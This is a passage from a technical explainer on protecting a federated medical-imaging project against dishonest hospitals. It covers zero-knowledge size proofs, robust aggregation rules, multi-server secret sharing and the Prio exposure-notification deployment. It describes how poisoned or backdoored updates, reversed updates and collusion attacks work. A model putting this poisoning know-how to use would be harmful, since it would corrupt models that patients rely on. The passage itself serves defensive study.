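The hospitals decide to limit the size of every update, because otherwise a single hospital could replace the model in one round. They also ask each member which of the project's diagnoses it has cases of. If fewer than five hospitals report cases of a diagnosis, they will collect separate test images for it from outside the project, because overall accuracy would not reveal an error planted in that diagnosis.

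## Limiting the size of hidden updates with proofs

A dishonest hospital would ignore a size limit, and the masks prevent the university from measuring any single update. Each hospital therefore has to attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its hidden update is within the limit and reveals nothing else about it. Lycklama and colleagues built RoFL, a system that adds such proofs to secure aggregation.

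### Committing to a hidden number

Without some way to fix the update in advance, a hospital could prove that one update is small and then send another. A commitment solves this. It works like a sealed envelope, because the hospital hands over a number that it can no longer change but that nobody else can read. A common type, the Pedersen commitment, combines a value w with a random mask r:

commitment = gʷ × hʳ

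Here g and h are public numbers, and the hospital keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime.

For example, let g be 2, h be 3 and the prime be 23. Exponents then wrap around at 11, because 2¹¹ and 3¹¹ both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. Three hospitals have updates of 3, 1 and 2 for one parameter, and masks of 4, 9 and 9. The masks add up to 22, which wraps around to 0, so they cancel.

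| Hospital | Update | Mask | Calculation | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2³ × 3⁴ = 648 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 2¹ × 3⁹ = 39,366 | 13 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 2² × 3⁹ = 78,732 | 3 |

The coordinator multiplies the commitments and gets 4 × 13 × 3 = 156, which leaves a remainder of 18. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the masks cancel and 18 must be the remainder of a power of 2. The first six powers of 2 leave remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16, 9 and 18, so the total of the updates is 6. In a real system, finding the exponent this way is impractical for a masked value but easy for the total, which is small enough to search for.

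The first hospital's commitment of 4 does not reveal its update, because an update of 0 with a mask of 3 would also give 4. With numbers this small, the hospital could use the same fact to change its story later. RoFL rules this out by having each hospital also send gʳ, which fixes the mask. The first hospital sends the remainder of 2⁴, which is 16. (A coordinator could work out the mask from a number this small, but not from one of realistic size.)

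These extra numbers also let the coordinator check that the masks cancel. The other two hospitals each send 6, and 16 × 6 × 6 = 576 leaves a remainder of 1, which is 2⁰, so the masks cancel. A hospital that used the wrong masks would change this result. Plain secure aggregation has no such check, but the check does not show which hospital cheated. If it fails, RoFL abandons the round and tries again with other participants, which a project with only 20 hospitals does not have.

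### Proving that a hidden number is small

A hospital can use a range proof to show that a committed number lies between 0 and 255. It can write the number as eight binary digits, commit to each digit, and then prove that each is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the number. A number such as 300 would need a ninth digit, so no valid proof exists for it.

A digit d is 0 or 1 exactly when d × (d − 1) = 0. To check all the digits at once, the coordinator chooses a random multiplier for each digit after the hospital has committed to them, and the hospital proves that the values of d × (d − 1), each times its multiplier, add up to zero. A false digit would pass only if the multipliers happened to make the sum zero anyway, which is extremely unlikely with the large numbers used in practice. The hospital mixes random numbers into its answers so that they reveal nothing else. In real systems,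 the hospital computes the multipliers itself from its commitments, using a hash function whose output it cannot control, so the whole proof fits in one message.

Limiting the norm of an update takes more work, because the norm depends on all 1,000,000 numbers at once. The hospital also commits to the square of each number and proves that the squares are correct and that their sum is below the square of the bound. It still has to prove that each number is small, because the arithmetic wraps around. If it wrapped around at 100, the square of 30 would become 0 instead of 900, so a huge update could appear to have a norm of 0.

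One round of RoFL combines these steps:

1. The coordinator announces the bound along with the current model.
2. Each hospital trains the model and, if its update exceeds the bound, scales it down to fit. It then rounds the numbers to 8 or 16 bits.
3. It masks the numbers, commits to them and sends the commitments with its proofs.
4. The coordinator verifies the proofs. If a proof fails, it discards that hospital's update and flags the hospital.
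5. It multiplies the remaining commitments, removes any leftover masks with the hospitals' help, and recovers the sum.

In the experiments, the rounding reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point. To save time, the coordinator can start the next round while verifying the previous one, and go back to the earlier model if a proof fails. But it must finish verifying before it unmasks the next sum. Otherwise a dishonest participant could slip in a model designed to leak the others' data, and the coordinator would receive that data.

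### Choosing the bound

A bound should be close to the size of honest updates. In a task with handwritten digits, Lycklama and colleagues found that a norm bound of 10 let backdoors through, while a bound of 0.1 slowed training because honest participants had to shrink their updates so much. A bound of 1 stopped backdoors on common inputs with hardly any loss of accuracy. For small colour photographs, the bound that was too loose was 30, the one that was too tight was 1, and the one that worked was 5, so a bound that works for one project may not suit another.

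A fixed bound also becomes too loose as training goes on, because honest participants' updates shrink as the model improves. RoFL can set a new bound each round. The coordinator can train on public data to see how large an update should be, or ask every participant for the size of its update and multiply the median by 1.5. Using the median itself would force half of the participants to shrink their updates.

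The hospitals don't need to prove the sizes they report, because a dishonest minority can hardly move the median. Suppose the 18 honest hospitals report sizes of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and so on up to 0.84. If the two dishonest hospitals both report 1,000, the median is 0.69 and the bound, which is 1.5 times the median, is 1.035. If they both report 0, the bound is 0.975. A bound of 1.5 times the average would be about 151 in the first case.

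Reporting sizes reveals a little about each update, which Lycklama and colleagues consider acceptable. They also argue that the protection still works if attackers know the bound. *AlphaFL*, by Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, instead keeps the bound secret even from the servers that enforce it, in case an attacker could exploit it.

Because hospitals' patients differ, a bound can also weaken honest updates. A specialist centre with unusual cases may send an honest update with a norm of 2, and shrinking it to meet a bound of 1 would halve its effect on the model. The organisers can look for this by asking each hospital how often it has to shrink its updates. They should also weight all hospitals equally, since each has 1,000 images. Otherwise, a hospital could increase its influence despite the bound by claiming more images.

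### What two dishonest hospitals can still contribute

With 20 hospitals and a bound of 1, one dishonest hospital can move the average by at most 1/20, or 0.05, in a round. Two can move it by at most 0.1, whereas without a bound either could move it anywhere. But if both push in the same direction for 100 rounds, they can move the model by 100 × 0.1 = 10, ten times the largest update a hospital may send.

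This figure applies if the honest hospitals never correct the change and the bound stays at 1. If the bound instead follows the median and falls by 2% per round, the total is only about 4.3.

A norm bound also lets the attacker choose which parameters to change. An update with a norm of 1 can change all 1,000,000 parameters by 0.001 each, or a single parameter by 1. The hospitals could instead limit the change to each parameter to 0.001, which would also keep the norm at or below 1. But honest updates are usually uneven, and this rule would cut off their largest changes. RoFL supports both norm bounds and per-parameter limits.

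### The cost with one coordinator

For an update of about 262,000 parameters, a participant in RoFL needed 157 seconds on a strong machine to prove the norm bound, and 514 seconds on a weaker one. The participant sent 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as the bare update, and the server needed about 20 seconds to check each participant. Computing time and data sent grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so each hospital in the invented project would need about 10 minutes and 286 megabytes per round, and the university would need about 25 minutes to check all 20. Over 100 rounds, each hospital would need 17 hours for proofs and send 29 gigabytes. This is inconvenient but feasible for hospitals, and probably not feasible for most phones.

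If the limit applies to each parameter separately, spot checks take much less computation than proofs about every parameter. After receiving the commitments, the coordinator asks for proofs about a random selection of parameters. If 0.5% of an attacker's parameters exceed the limit, checking about 3,700 parameters leaves only a 1 in 100 million chance of missing every violation. Spot checks reduced a participant's proof time for 262,000 parameters from 154 seconds to 9. Lycklama and colleagues admit that an attacker who changes only a few parameters could escape detection, but think such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. Bell and colleagues reject spot checks in a similar system because changing one or a few entries by a large amount can corrupt a model. Without a limit on the size of those few changes, Bell and colleagues' position seems safer.

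RoFL can also save time by restricting training to a smaller set of directions, each of which changes many parameters together, instead of adjusting each parameter separately. For a network of 273,000 parameters, using 40,000 directions cut the time per round from an estimated 2,250 seconds to 208, but accuracy fell from 85% to 82%.

ACORN, which Bell and colleagues designed, sends far less data than RoFL because a participant commits to its whole update with a single 32-byte number. RoFL needs separate commitments for each parameter, which would take up more than 33 megabytes for about a million parameters. For an update of about a million 16-bit numbers, an ACORN participant using one laptop thread needed 296 seconds and sent 3.4 megabytes, most of which was the masked update itself. A recent phone took about three times as long.

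ACORN's range proof also avoids binary digits. To show that a hidden number x lies between 0 and 15, a participant computes 4 × x × (15 − x) + 1 and proves that the result is a sum of three squares. If x is 5, the result is 201, which is 14² + 2² + 1². If x is 20, the result is −399, which is negative and so cannot be a sum of squares. The participant also has to prove that none of the numbers is large enough to wrap around, using a looser test that takes less computation.

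ACORN has two versions. In ACORN-detect, any failed check stops the round, so one dishonest participant can block it. ACORN-robust removes the offender and continues, but assumes that the server follows the protocol. Both members of each pair of participants commit to the mask they share, so a false mask shows up as a mismatch. This does not catch a false mask if both members are dishonest, so participants must commit before they learn who their partners are. The method suits large groups better than a group of 20, where the two dishonest hospitals could easily end up as partners.

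*Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reduced the computation further by estimating the norm instead of proving it exactly. For example, the update (3, 4) has a norm of 5. Multiplying it entry by entry with the list (1, 1) and adding the results gives 7, while the list (1, −1) gives −1. The average of the squares, 49 and 1, is 25, or 5². For a long update, a limited number of random lists gives a good estimate, so a participant has to prove only that these few results are small.

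RiseFL was up to 28 times faster than ACORN and 53 times faster than RoFL on the participant's side. It requires a majority of participants to be honest. An update slightly above the bound may pass, but this matters little in practice, because an update with a norm of 1.05 does hardly more harm than one with a norm of 1, and the chance of passing falls as the norm grows.

### Splitting each update between two servers

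Proofs can use simpler arithmetic if two servers share the work. Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh introduced this approach in 2017 with a system called Prio. A hospital with an update of 5 might send 31 to one server and 74 to the other. The shares add up to 105, which becomes 5 if the arithmetic wraps around at 100, but each share alone is a random number. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and adding the two totals gives the sum of the updates. The servers also jointly check a proof for each update without seeing the update itself.

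Early versions of Prio made participants send much more data for long updates because they had to split every binary digit separately. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2024) removed most of this extra data. Its servers first check the update's sum of squares in wrap-around arithmetic, then multiply the update by random lists of −1, 0 and 1 to detect whether any wrapping has occurred. For 1,000,000 parameters, the proof added only 0.49% to the 8 megabytes a participant had to send anyway, compared with more than 1,500% for earlier methods.

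All of this depends on the servers not pooling their shares. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled to arrange this even with an outside non-profit organisation as the second operator. A dishonest server, alone or with a participant, might also alter the result. *AlphaFL* protects against this by attaching secret check values to the shares, so that an honest server notices any change. When the servers did not collude with participants, *AlphaFL* took 25% to 79% longer than ELSA, an earlier two-server system with weaker protection.

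| System | Servers | Cost for a participant | Trust it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | 1 | 157 seconds and 75 MB for 262,000 parameters | Server follows the protocol, or the result may be wrong |
| ACORN-detect | 1 | 296 seconds and 3.4 MB for about a million | The same, and nobody blocks the rounds |
| RiseFL | 1 | Up to 28 times faster than ACORN | Most participants are honest, and the server checks inputs properly |
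| PINE | 2 | About 8 MB for a million | The servers do not collude, and both compute the sum correctly |
| AlphaFL | 2 | 25% to 79% longer running time than ELSA | At least one server is honest |

The developers took these measurements on different machines, so the times are only roughly comparable. In the single-server systems, updates stay private even if the server doesn't follow the protocol, as long as the participants check that they all received the same model.

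The 20 hospitals choose ACORN-detect. Five minutes of computing per round is a small burden for them, and they do not have to find and audit a second operator. If a hospital's size proof fails, the university knows which hospital it was and can repeat the round without it, since the protocol stops before revealing any sum. If the masks don't match, the university cannot identify the culprit, so the contract requires every hospital to let an independent auditor examine its software, which a phone company could not do with millions of users.

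### Prio in the COVID-19 pandemic

Public health authorities have used Prio on a large scale, though to collect statistics rather than to train a model. In 2020, Apple and Google introduced a system that let phones warn their owners of possible exposure to COVID-19. Phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth, and a phone alerted its owner if it had been near the phone of someone who later tested positive. The system protected privacy so well that authorities could not tell how many alerts it sent. *Supporting Pandemic Response using GAEN and ENPA*, a presentation from the research organisation MITRE (Hankus, 2023), lists "Too much privacy" as one of the drawbacks.

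Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes the solution. Phone owners could agree to share figures such as the number of alerts they had received, and several organisations divided the work so that none of them could read an individual report:

- **Apple and Google** each received encrypted reports from their own users' phones. They checked that each report came from a genuine device, removed details such as internet addresses, and passed the two shares on.
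- **The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG)**, a non-profit organisation, ran one of the two Prio servers. The Linux Foundation's public health branch paid for it.
- **The US National Cancer Institute**, part of the National Institutes of Health, ran the other.
- **MITRE** added the two servers' totals and showed the results to the health authorities.

Each report was a list of zeros and ones. The list for the number of alerts, for example, had one entry for each range of values, and the phone put a 1 in the range that applied. It then flipped each entry with a probability of about 1 in 3,000 to provide some differential privacy, and proved that every entry was 0 or 1. A dishonest phone could therefore add at most 1 to any count per report, but it could still lie about having received an alert or put a 1 in every range.

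A report with two entries, 1 and 0, shows how the proof works. The phone finds the line that takes these values at x = 1 and x = 2, which is f(x) = 2 − x. It subtracts 1 to get a second line, g(x) = 1 − x, and computes the product h(x) = f(x) × g(x). Because each entry is 0 or 1, h is zero at both positions. The phone splits all this between the servers, which check that f × g = h at a random point that the phone could not predict. At x = 7, f is −5, g is −6 and h is 30, so the report passes.

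If the phone had reported 1 and 5 instead, f would be 4x − 3 and g would be 4x − 4. Their product is 20 at x = 2, but the servers accept only an h that is zero there, so the phone would have to send a false h. At x = 7, the false h would equal the true product, 600, only by luck. In the real system, f and g also pass through an extra random point so that checking them reveals nothing about the report.

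Running the system was harder than understanding its mathematics. ISRG and its partners put the two Prio servers in different companies' clouds, Amazon's and Google's, so that neither provider held both shares (Geoghegan, 2022, *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*). A program on Amazon's cloud then needed four exchanges of credentials to fetch a file from Google's, and a mistake in any of them could have undermined the privacy that the cryptography provided. Testing was also difficult because corrupted intermediate results look just like valid ones. For testing, the partners had to build versions of the phone software with the random flipping turned off.

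By 2023, the system had processed 61.9 billion data points, according to Hankus, and 16 US jurisdictions and five elsewhere had joined. Health authorities used it to track alerts and to estimate the effects of changing the settings. This shows that independent organisations can run separate servers for years, despite the difficulties Lycklama and colleagues heard about, although bringing these organisations together took a pandemic and the involvement of two of the world's largest companies and a government institute.

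Apple and Google shut down exposure notifications on 18 September 2023, according to Wehealth's *Exposure Notifications*. ISRG used its experience to build Divvi Up, a general service for collecting statistics privately. Since early 2021, ISRG's engineers have also been helping to write an internet standard that would let servers from different organisations work together without a custom design each time.

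The standard was still unfinished in late 2026. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) reached draft number 20 on 21 October. The working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, had reached consensus and was waiting for a write-up, a revision and another document. It had originally aimed to send the protocol for approval in December 2023. The cryptography is in a companion document, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), which was also still a draft in August.

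The protocol keeps individual reports private if at least one of the two servers is honest. The draft covers counts, sums, lists of numbers and histograms, but does not include a norm bound. Hospitals that wanted to use the protocol for model updates would have to add a method such as PINE themselves.

### What a size limit cannot stop

A proof of size doesn't show how a hospital produced its update. A hospital could skip the training, invent 1,000,000 numbers, scale them to a norm of 1 and still prove that they are within the bound. An update trained on data with honest mistakes, such as the wrong tumour outlines at FeTS Site 48, can also pass.

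Lycklama and colleagues found that, with a suitable bound on update size, rewriting an update worked little better than following the protocol with poisoned data. Attackers can still plant errors on rare inputs, and Rothblum and colleagues acknowledge that no method can completely prevent model poisoning.

A size limit also doesn't restrict an update's direction. Suppose an honest update is (0.3, 0.4), which has a norm of 0.5. A dishonest hospital can send (−0.3, −0.4), which has the same norm and cancels the honest update. Both pass the test, and the university sees only that the model has improved less than it should have. It could spot the reversed update if it could compare it with the others, but the proofs don't show how one hospital's update relates to another's.

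## Filtering out outliers among hidden updates

Robust aggregation rules compare the hospitals' updates and limit or remove any that stand out, such as an update that points the opposite way from the rest. They run quickly when the updates are visible but need far more computation when the updates are hidden. Either way, they can wrongly treat an honest hospital with unusual patients as dishonest.

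### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose five hospitals report 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 3.0 and −50 for one parameter, and the −50 is dishonest. The mean is −8.8, so one hospital has reversed the direction of training. The median is 1.0. The trimmed mean, which here drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, is also 1.0.

Krum, a rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks the update with the closest neighbours. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVEFL*, give the formula. With n participants, of which up to f are dishonest, an update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 updates closest to it, and the lowest score wins. In the example, that means two neighbours:

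| Report | Two closest reports | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 3.0 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 3.61 + 4.00 = 7.61 |
| −50 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 2,590.81 + 2,601 = 5,191.81 |

Krum therefore picks 1.0 as well. The rules differ more on whole updates. The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, so a hospital that is extreme in one parameter still counts in the others. Krum compares whole updates and keeps only one, so in a project with 20 hospitals each round would use only 1,000 of the 20,000 images. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several updates with low scores. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) describes a version that would keep 13 of the 20 updates if the hospitals plan for two dishonest participants,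 and at least five of the seven it drops would come from honest hospitals.

### What filtering costs unusual hospitals

The 3.0 in the example came from an honest hospital with unusual patients. The mean of the four honest reports is 1.5, but all three rules return 1.0. They would also return 1.0 if that hospital had sent 30, so it has no influence on this parameter, however much its patients need the change. Its patients will still be unusual in the next round, so the same thing will happen again. The finished model will probably serve them worse than it serves other hospitals' patients, although their hospital did the same amount of work.

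The median can even discard all the information in the hospitals' updates. Suppose three honest hospitals each treat a disease that the others never see, and each disease depends on a different model parameter. Their updates are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Averaging them gives a third in every position, so the model learns a little about each disease, whereas taking the median gives zero in every position and the model learns nothing.

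Differences between honest hospitals also help attackers. When dishonest participants are a minority, the median always lies within the range of the honest values, but this helps only if that range is narrow. Suppose two honest hospitals report 0.9 and 1.0 because they treat mostly children, and two others report 3.0 and 3.1 because they treat mostly adults. A fifth, dishonest hospital can choose which group of patients the model will suit by sending −50 to make the median 1.0, or 50 to make it 3.0.

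Allouah and colleagues conclude that when participants' data differ greatly, robustness has an unavoidable cost, whatever defence the coordinator uses.

### Mixing each update with its neighbours

Blending the updates before filtering them can reduce this problem. In nearest neighbour mixing, the coordinator replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. In the five-value example, n − f is four. The four values closest to 0.9 are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, so 0.9 becomes their average, 1.5. The other three honest reports also become 1.5, while −50 becomes −11.75. The median and Krum then both return 1.5, which is the mean of the honest reports.

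The result is this good only because the attacker's value was so far from the others. If the dishonest hospital sends −0.5 instead, its value is closer than 3.0 to those of the three ordinary hospitals, so it replaces 3.0 in their averages. Those averages and the final result all become 0.625. Without mixing, the median would have been 1.0.

Mixing still helped in experiments. Egger and Bitar simulated 40 participants, 10 of them dishonest, who trained a simple model to read handwritten digits. The participants' data differed strongly. The table shows the best accuracy each rule reached, in percent:

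| Attack | Krum | Krum with mixing | Multi-Krum | Multi-Krum with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels | 62.1 | 89.7 | 87.1 | 89.3 |
| Small shifts that stay within the honest spread | 74.0 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 86.9 |
| Reversed updates | 45.5 | 61.5 | 52.8 | 61.1 |
| A reversed version of the honest average | 23.5 | 52.2 | 45.5 | 60.0 |

Krum gained at least 12 points under every attack. Multi-Krum gained clearly only under the two reversal attacks, and its gains under the other two were no larger than the variation between runs. Even with mixing, accuracy under the reversal attacks stayed near 60% or below, and a model that inaccurate would be useless in a hospital. But a quarter of the participants were dishonest in these tests, compared with a tenth in the hospitals' project.

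### Why comparing hidden numbers is expensive

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the Paillier scheme, for example, the server can add two encrypted numbers or multiply an encrypted number by a known one, which is enough to compute an average. A median also requires knowing which of two numbers is larger, and encryption is meant to hide that. More powerful schemes can imitate a comparison with a long chain of additions and multiplications, but the server has to repeat the chain for many pairs of hospitals and for every parameter.

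Secret shares have a similar limitation. In the earlier example, a hospital hid the number 9 as the starting height of a line and gave out the shares 15, 21 and 27. Suppose another hospital hides 4 in the same way, with the shares 5, 6 and 7.

- **Adding the shares** gives 20, 27 and 34. These lie on a line that starts at 13, which is 9 + 4. Two shares are still enough to find the start.
- **Multiplying the shares** gives 75, 126 and 189. These lie on a curve that starts at 36, which is 9 × 4, but finding the start of a curve takes three shares.

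No such shortcut exists for comparisons, such as checking whether 9 is larger than 4. According to *RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang, 2024), existing methods of ranking secret-shared numbers need a number of message rounds that grows with the logarithm of the range of values. For 16-bit numbers, that would mean about 16 message rounds in every training round.

Allouah and colleagues collected times for combining the updates of nine participants once:

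| | Visible updates | Homomorphically encrypted updates |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.00005 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Robust rule | 0.0002 seconds | more than 2 minutes |

The two-minute figure is for a model with 713,000 parameters and the others are for 1.25 million, so the gap between models of equal size would be wider than the table shows. The rules run under encryption were the median and the trimmed mean, which suit encryption better than other robust rules because they let the server process many parameters in one operation.

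Allouah and colleagues call this impractical because training takes several hundred rounds, but for hospitals it may only be slow. Twenty hospitals form 190 pairs instead of 36, and their model is 1.4 times as large. If the time grows in proportion to both, a round might take about 15 minutes and a hundred rounds about a day. Other encrypted filters are much slower. Mai and colleagues tested three with 100 to 400 participants and 1.6 million parameters, and a single round took between 30 hours and six and a half days. All three also require two parties that do not collude.

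Newer designs are faster mainly because they avoid most of the comparisons. Some shrink the updates before comparing them. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) does this under Paillier encryption, and a two-server version described below cut the running time from hours to minutes. Other designs compare each update with a single reference instead of with every other update, or disguise the numbers and then compare them without encryption.

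### Similarity scores on secret shares

RFLPA, the system that Mai and colleagues built, needs only one server, but that server must have a small set of correctly labelled examples, such as 200 images. The server trains on them to produce a reference update. Each participant's update then gets a trust score according to how closely its direction matches the reference, using a rule called FLTrust:

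trust score = (update · reference) / (size of update × size of reference), or 0 if this is negative

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose the reference is (0.3, 0.4), which has a size of 0.5. A hospital that sends (0.4, 0.3) gets a score of 0.24/0.25 = 0.96. The reversed update (−0.3, −0.4), which passed the size test in the previous section, gets −1, which becomes 0. The server weights each update by its score when averaging, so the reversed one has no effect.

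The participants calculate these scores together on secret shares:

1. Each participant scales its update to the same size as the reference and sends every other participant an encrypted share of it through the server.
2. The participants multiply and add shares to obtain shares of each update's size and similarity to the reference.
3. The server reconstructs only these results, checks the sizes and announces the trust scores.
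4. The participants compute the weighted average on their shares, and the server reconstructs it.

Each curve hides several numbers at once, so participants send less data. For a model with 1.6 million parameters, each RFLPA participant sent about 82.5 megabytes per round, regardless of the size of the group. BREA, an earlier system based on Krum, needed 1,910 megabytes with 300 participants. With 100 participants, RFLPA required 3.4 minutes of computing from each participant and 6.7 minutes from the server. With the hospitals' smaller model, each hospital would send about 52 megabytes.

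When 30% of participants sent random numbers, RFLPA reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits and 69% on small colour photographs, compared with 32% and 13% for plain averaging. Without attackers, RFLPA was about two percentage points less accurate than plain averaging. It also withstood attacks when most participants held only one kind of image.

These results depend on the reference images. A collection of 200 has only an 18% chance of including a disease that appears in 1 of 1,000 scans. A specialist centre that sends (0.4, −0.3) gets a score of 0, the same as the attacker. Mai and colleagues tested backdoors with artificial triggers, but not the rare-disease errors that worry the hospitals most.

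The scores can also leak private information. In Raggio and colleagues' membership attack, the coordinator measured how closely each centre's update matched the gradient of a scan it already held. A dishonest university could use such a scan as its reference, and RFLPA would then give it this measurement for every hospital. The hospitals would not notice, because they receive only shares of the reference update. To prevent this, the hospitals could agree on the reference images beforehand and let an auditor recompute the reference update.

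A group without reference images can instead use Krum on secret shares, but the coordinator then learns the distance between every pair of updates. With twenty hospitals, there are only 190 distances for updates that contain 20 million numbers in total, so the distances mainly show which hospitals have similar patients. The leak would be serious if the model had only one parameter, because the distances and the average would together reveal every hospital's value, except that the values could be mirrored around the average.

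Egger and Bitar's protocol adds neighbour mixing to this. The coordinator uses the distances to choose each update's neighbours, then retrieves their sum without revealing to the participants which updates it chose. The protocol works if the number of participants, n, is greater than both 3b and 2(z + b), where b is the number of dishonest participants and z the number who may collude by pooling what they know. With 20 hospitals, two of them dishonest, it tolerates up to seven colluding with one another, provided none colludes with the coordinator.

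The mixing makes each participant's data grow with the number of parameters times the square of the number of participants, which is on the order of 400 million numbers per round for the 20 hospitals. Egger and Bitar therefore suggest sending much shorter updates. Each participant shifts the model's parameters slightly back and forth along a few shared random directions and reports only how much the error changes along each one. Fine-tuning a language model of 355 million parameters took five numbers per step, but it required 20,000 steps. They tested this with 15 participants, three of them dishonest, and reached accuracy comparable to that of a method without privacy.

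*Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trust score with a formula that uses only additions and multiplications, so that even the scores stay hidden. The protection holds however much computing power an attacker has. The method requires either a very large amount of data, which grows with at least the cube of the number of participants, or a trusted outsider who helps once before training. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses shares that allow almost any calculation, but the results are approximate, and the noise in the shares limits leakage without eliminating it.

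### Two or more servers

If two servers hold shares of every update, they can compare the updates themselves, with little extra work for the hospitals. Each server can add its shares alone, but the servers have to exchange messages for every multiplication. Running Krum on 20 updates of 1,000,000 parameters takes 190 million multiplications, because each of the 190 distances between pairs of updates takes one multiplication per parameter.

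Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) greatly reduced the number of multiplications in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*. Their system, ABBR, compresses each update to a few thousand numbers, each the sum of all the update's parameters with randomly chosen plus and minus signs. Both servers use the same signs, so they can compress the updates using only additions. Distances between compressed updates are usually close to those between the original updates. With about 2,000 numbers per update, the hospitals' 190 million multiplications would fall to 380,000.

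| | Ordinary method | With compression |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum, 16 participants, 2.8 million parameters | 980 seconds, 970 GB between servers | 17 seconds, 0.7 GB |
| FLAME (a filter that groups similar updates), 32 participants, 11 million parameters | 14,840 seconds | 133 seconds |

Compression does not help with the median or the trimmed mean, which need every parameter separately.

Because the compressed distances are slightly inaccurate, a harmful update may pass the filter. As a precaution, ABBR shrinks every accepted update larger than the median to the size of the smallest update. This also weakens large updates from honest specialist centres. It seems open to abuse too, since a dishonest hospital could send an almost empty update and so shrink all the larger ones to almost nothing. A fixed lower limit on size would prevent this.

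PRoVeFL, designed by Kasyap and colleagues, can also compute a trimmed mean. The servers jointly create an encrypted secret number that none of them knows, and each participant multiplies its update by this number before sending it. The servers then decrypt only the differences between the disguised updates. If the secret number is 7, the difference between 1.1 and 3.0 appears as 13.3, so the servers can tell which value is larger but not by how much. With 50 participants and 100,000 parameters, the trimmed mean required 0.8 gigabytes of data, Krum 3.2 and FLTrust 0.13. The servers check each other's calculations, and the updates are meant to stay private if at least one server is honest.

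The disguise still reveals the relative sizes of the differences between values, because all the values carry the same secret multiplier. The servers can see, for example, that the gap between 1.1 and 3.0 is 19 times the gap between 1.0 and 1.1. Anyone who knew the multiplier could combine the differences with the published average to recover every update. Kasyap and colleagues add small random offsets to stop a dishonest participant and a server from working out the multiplier together. But the offsets must be small enough to preserve the order of the values, so they hardly disguise large differences.

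A careless two-server design can let one colluding participant expose everyone's updates, as Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025) point out about LSFL in *DSFL*. In LSFL, a hospital with an update of 5 might add a random 2 for the first server and subtract it for the second, so the servers receive 7 and 3. To filter the updates, the second server halves its 3, subtracts the average of all the updates, say 4, and sends the result, −2.5, to the first. The first server is not supposed to know the average, but if a participant reveals enough for it to work out the 4, it can add this to −2.5, double the result to get 3, and average 3 with its own 7 to recover the hospital's 5.

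### Comparing the sums of small groups

The coordinator can also divide the participants into groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and compare the group averages. Because it can see these averages, it can apply any filtering rule to them. This takes little more work than ordinary secure aggregation.

The group size has to suit both goals. Two dishonest hospitals can spoil at most two groups, so the median works if there are at least five groups. For 20 hospitals, this means groups of four. Suppose ordinary hospitals send 1.0 for a parameter and a specialist centre sends 3.0. A group of three ordinary hospitals and the specialist centre averages 1.5, which is much closer to the 1.0 of other honest groups than 3.0 is. Averaging in small groups before filtering, called bucketing, is a known remedy for differing data even where privacy is no concern. But when a group contains an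 attacker, the filter discards its three honest members too.

Xia and colleagues object that this approach reveals each group's sum, which hides a hospital's update less well than the sum of all 20 does. If both dishonest hospitals were in the same group and colluded with the university, only two updates in that group's sum would be unknown to them.

The coordinator can trace attackers by changing the groups every round. In each round, an honest hospital has about a 30% chance of sharing a group with at least one of the two dishonest ones. If the coordinator can recognise the spoiled groups each time, then after five rounds there is only about a 4% chance that any honest hospital has been in a spoiled group every time. But five rounds produce 25 group sums for the 20 hospitals. If the updates stayed the same, this could be enough to calculate each one, as in the earlier example of sums that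 cover different participants. Real updates change between rounds, but regrouping still reveals more about honest hospitals as it gets better at identifying dishonest ones.

DSFL, which Herath and colleagues propose as a replacement for LSFL, divides participants into groups and uses two servers. It gives participants credits or penalties according to how far their group deviates from the others. Herath and colleagues tested it with up to 30% dishonest participants and report a running time of 56 milliseconds and about 1.1 megabytes of data per round. This makes it one of the most efficient filters for hidden updates, but the savings come from avoiding encryption, not from encrypting more efficiently.

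### Filtering inside a sealed processor

Trusted hardware avoids comparing encrypted numbers, because a sealed area of the processor decrypts the updates before filtering them. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) explains how participants can use such an area without trusting the computer's owner. The processor produces a signed report containing a hash of the running program, and the manufacturer vouches for the signing key. A hospital checks that the hash matches the program it has approved, then sets up a shared secret key with the sealed program and uses it to send its update encrypted.

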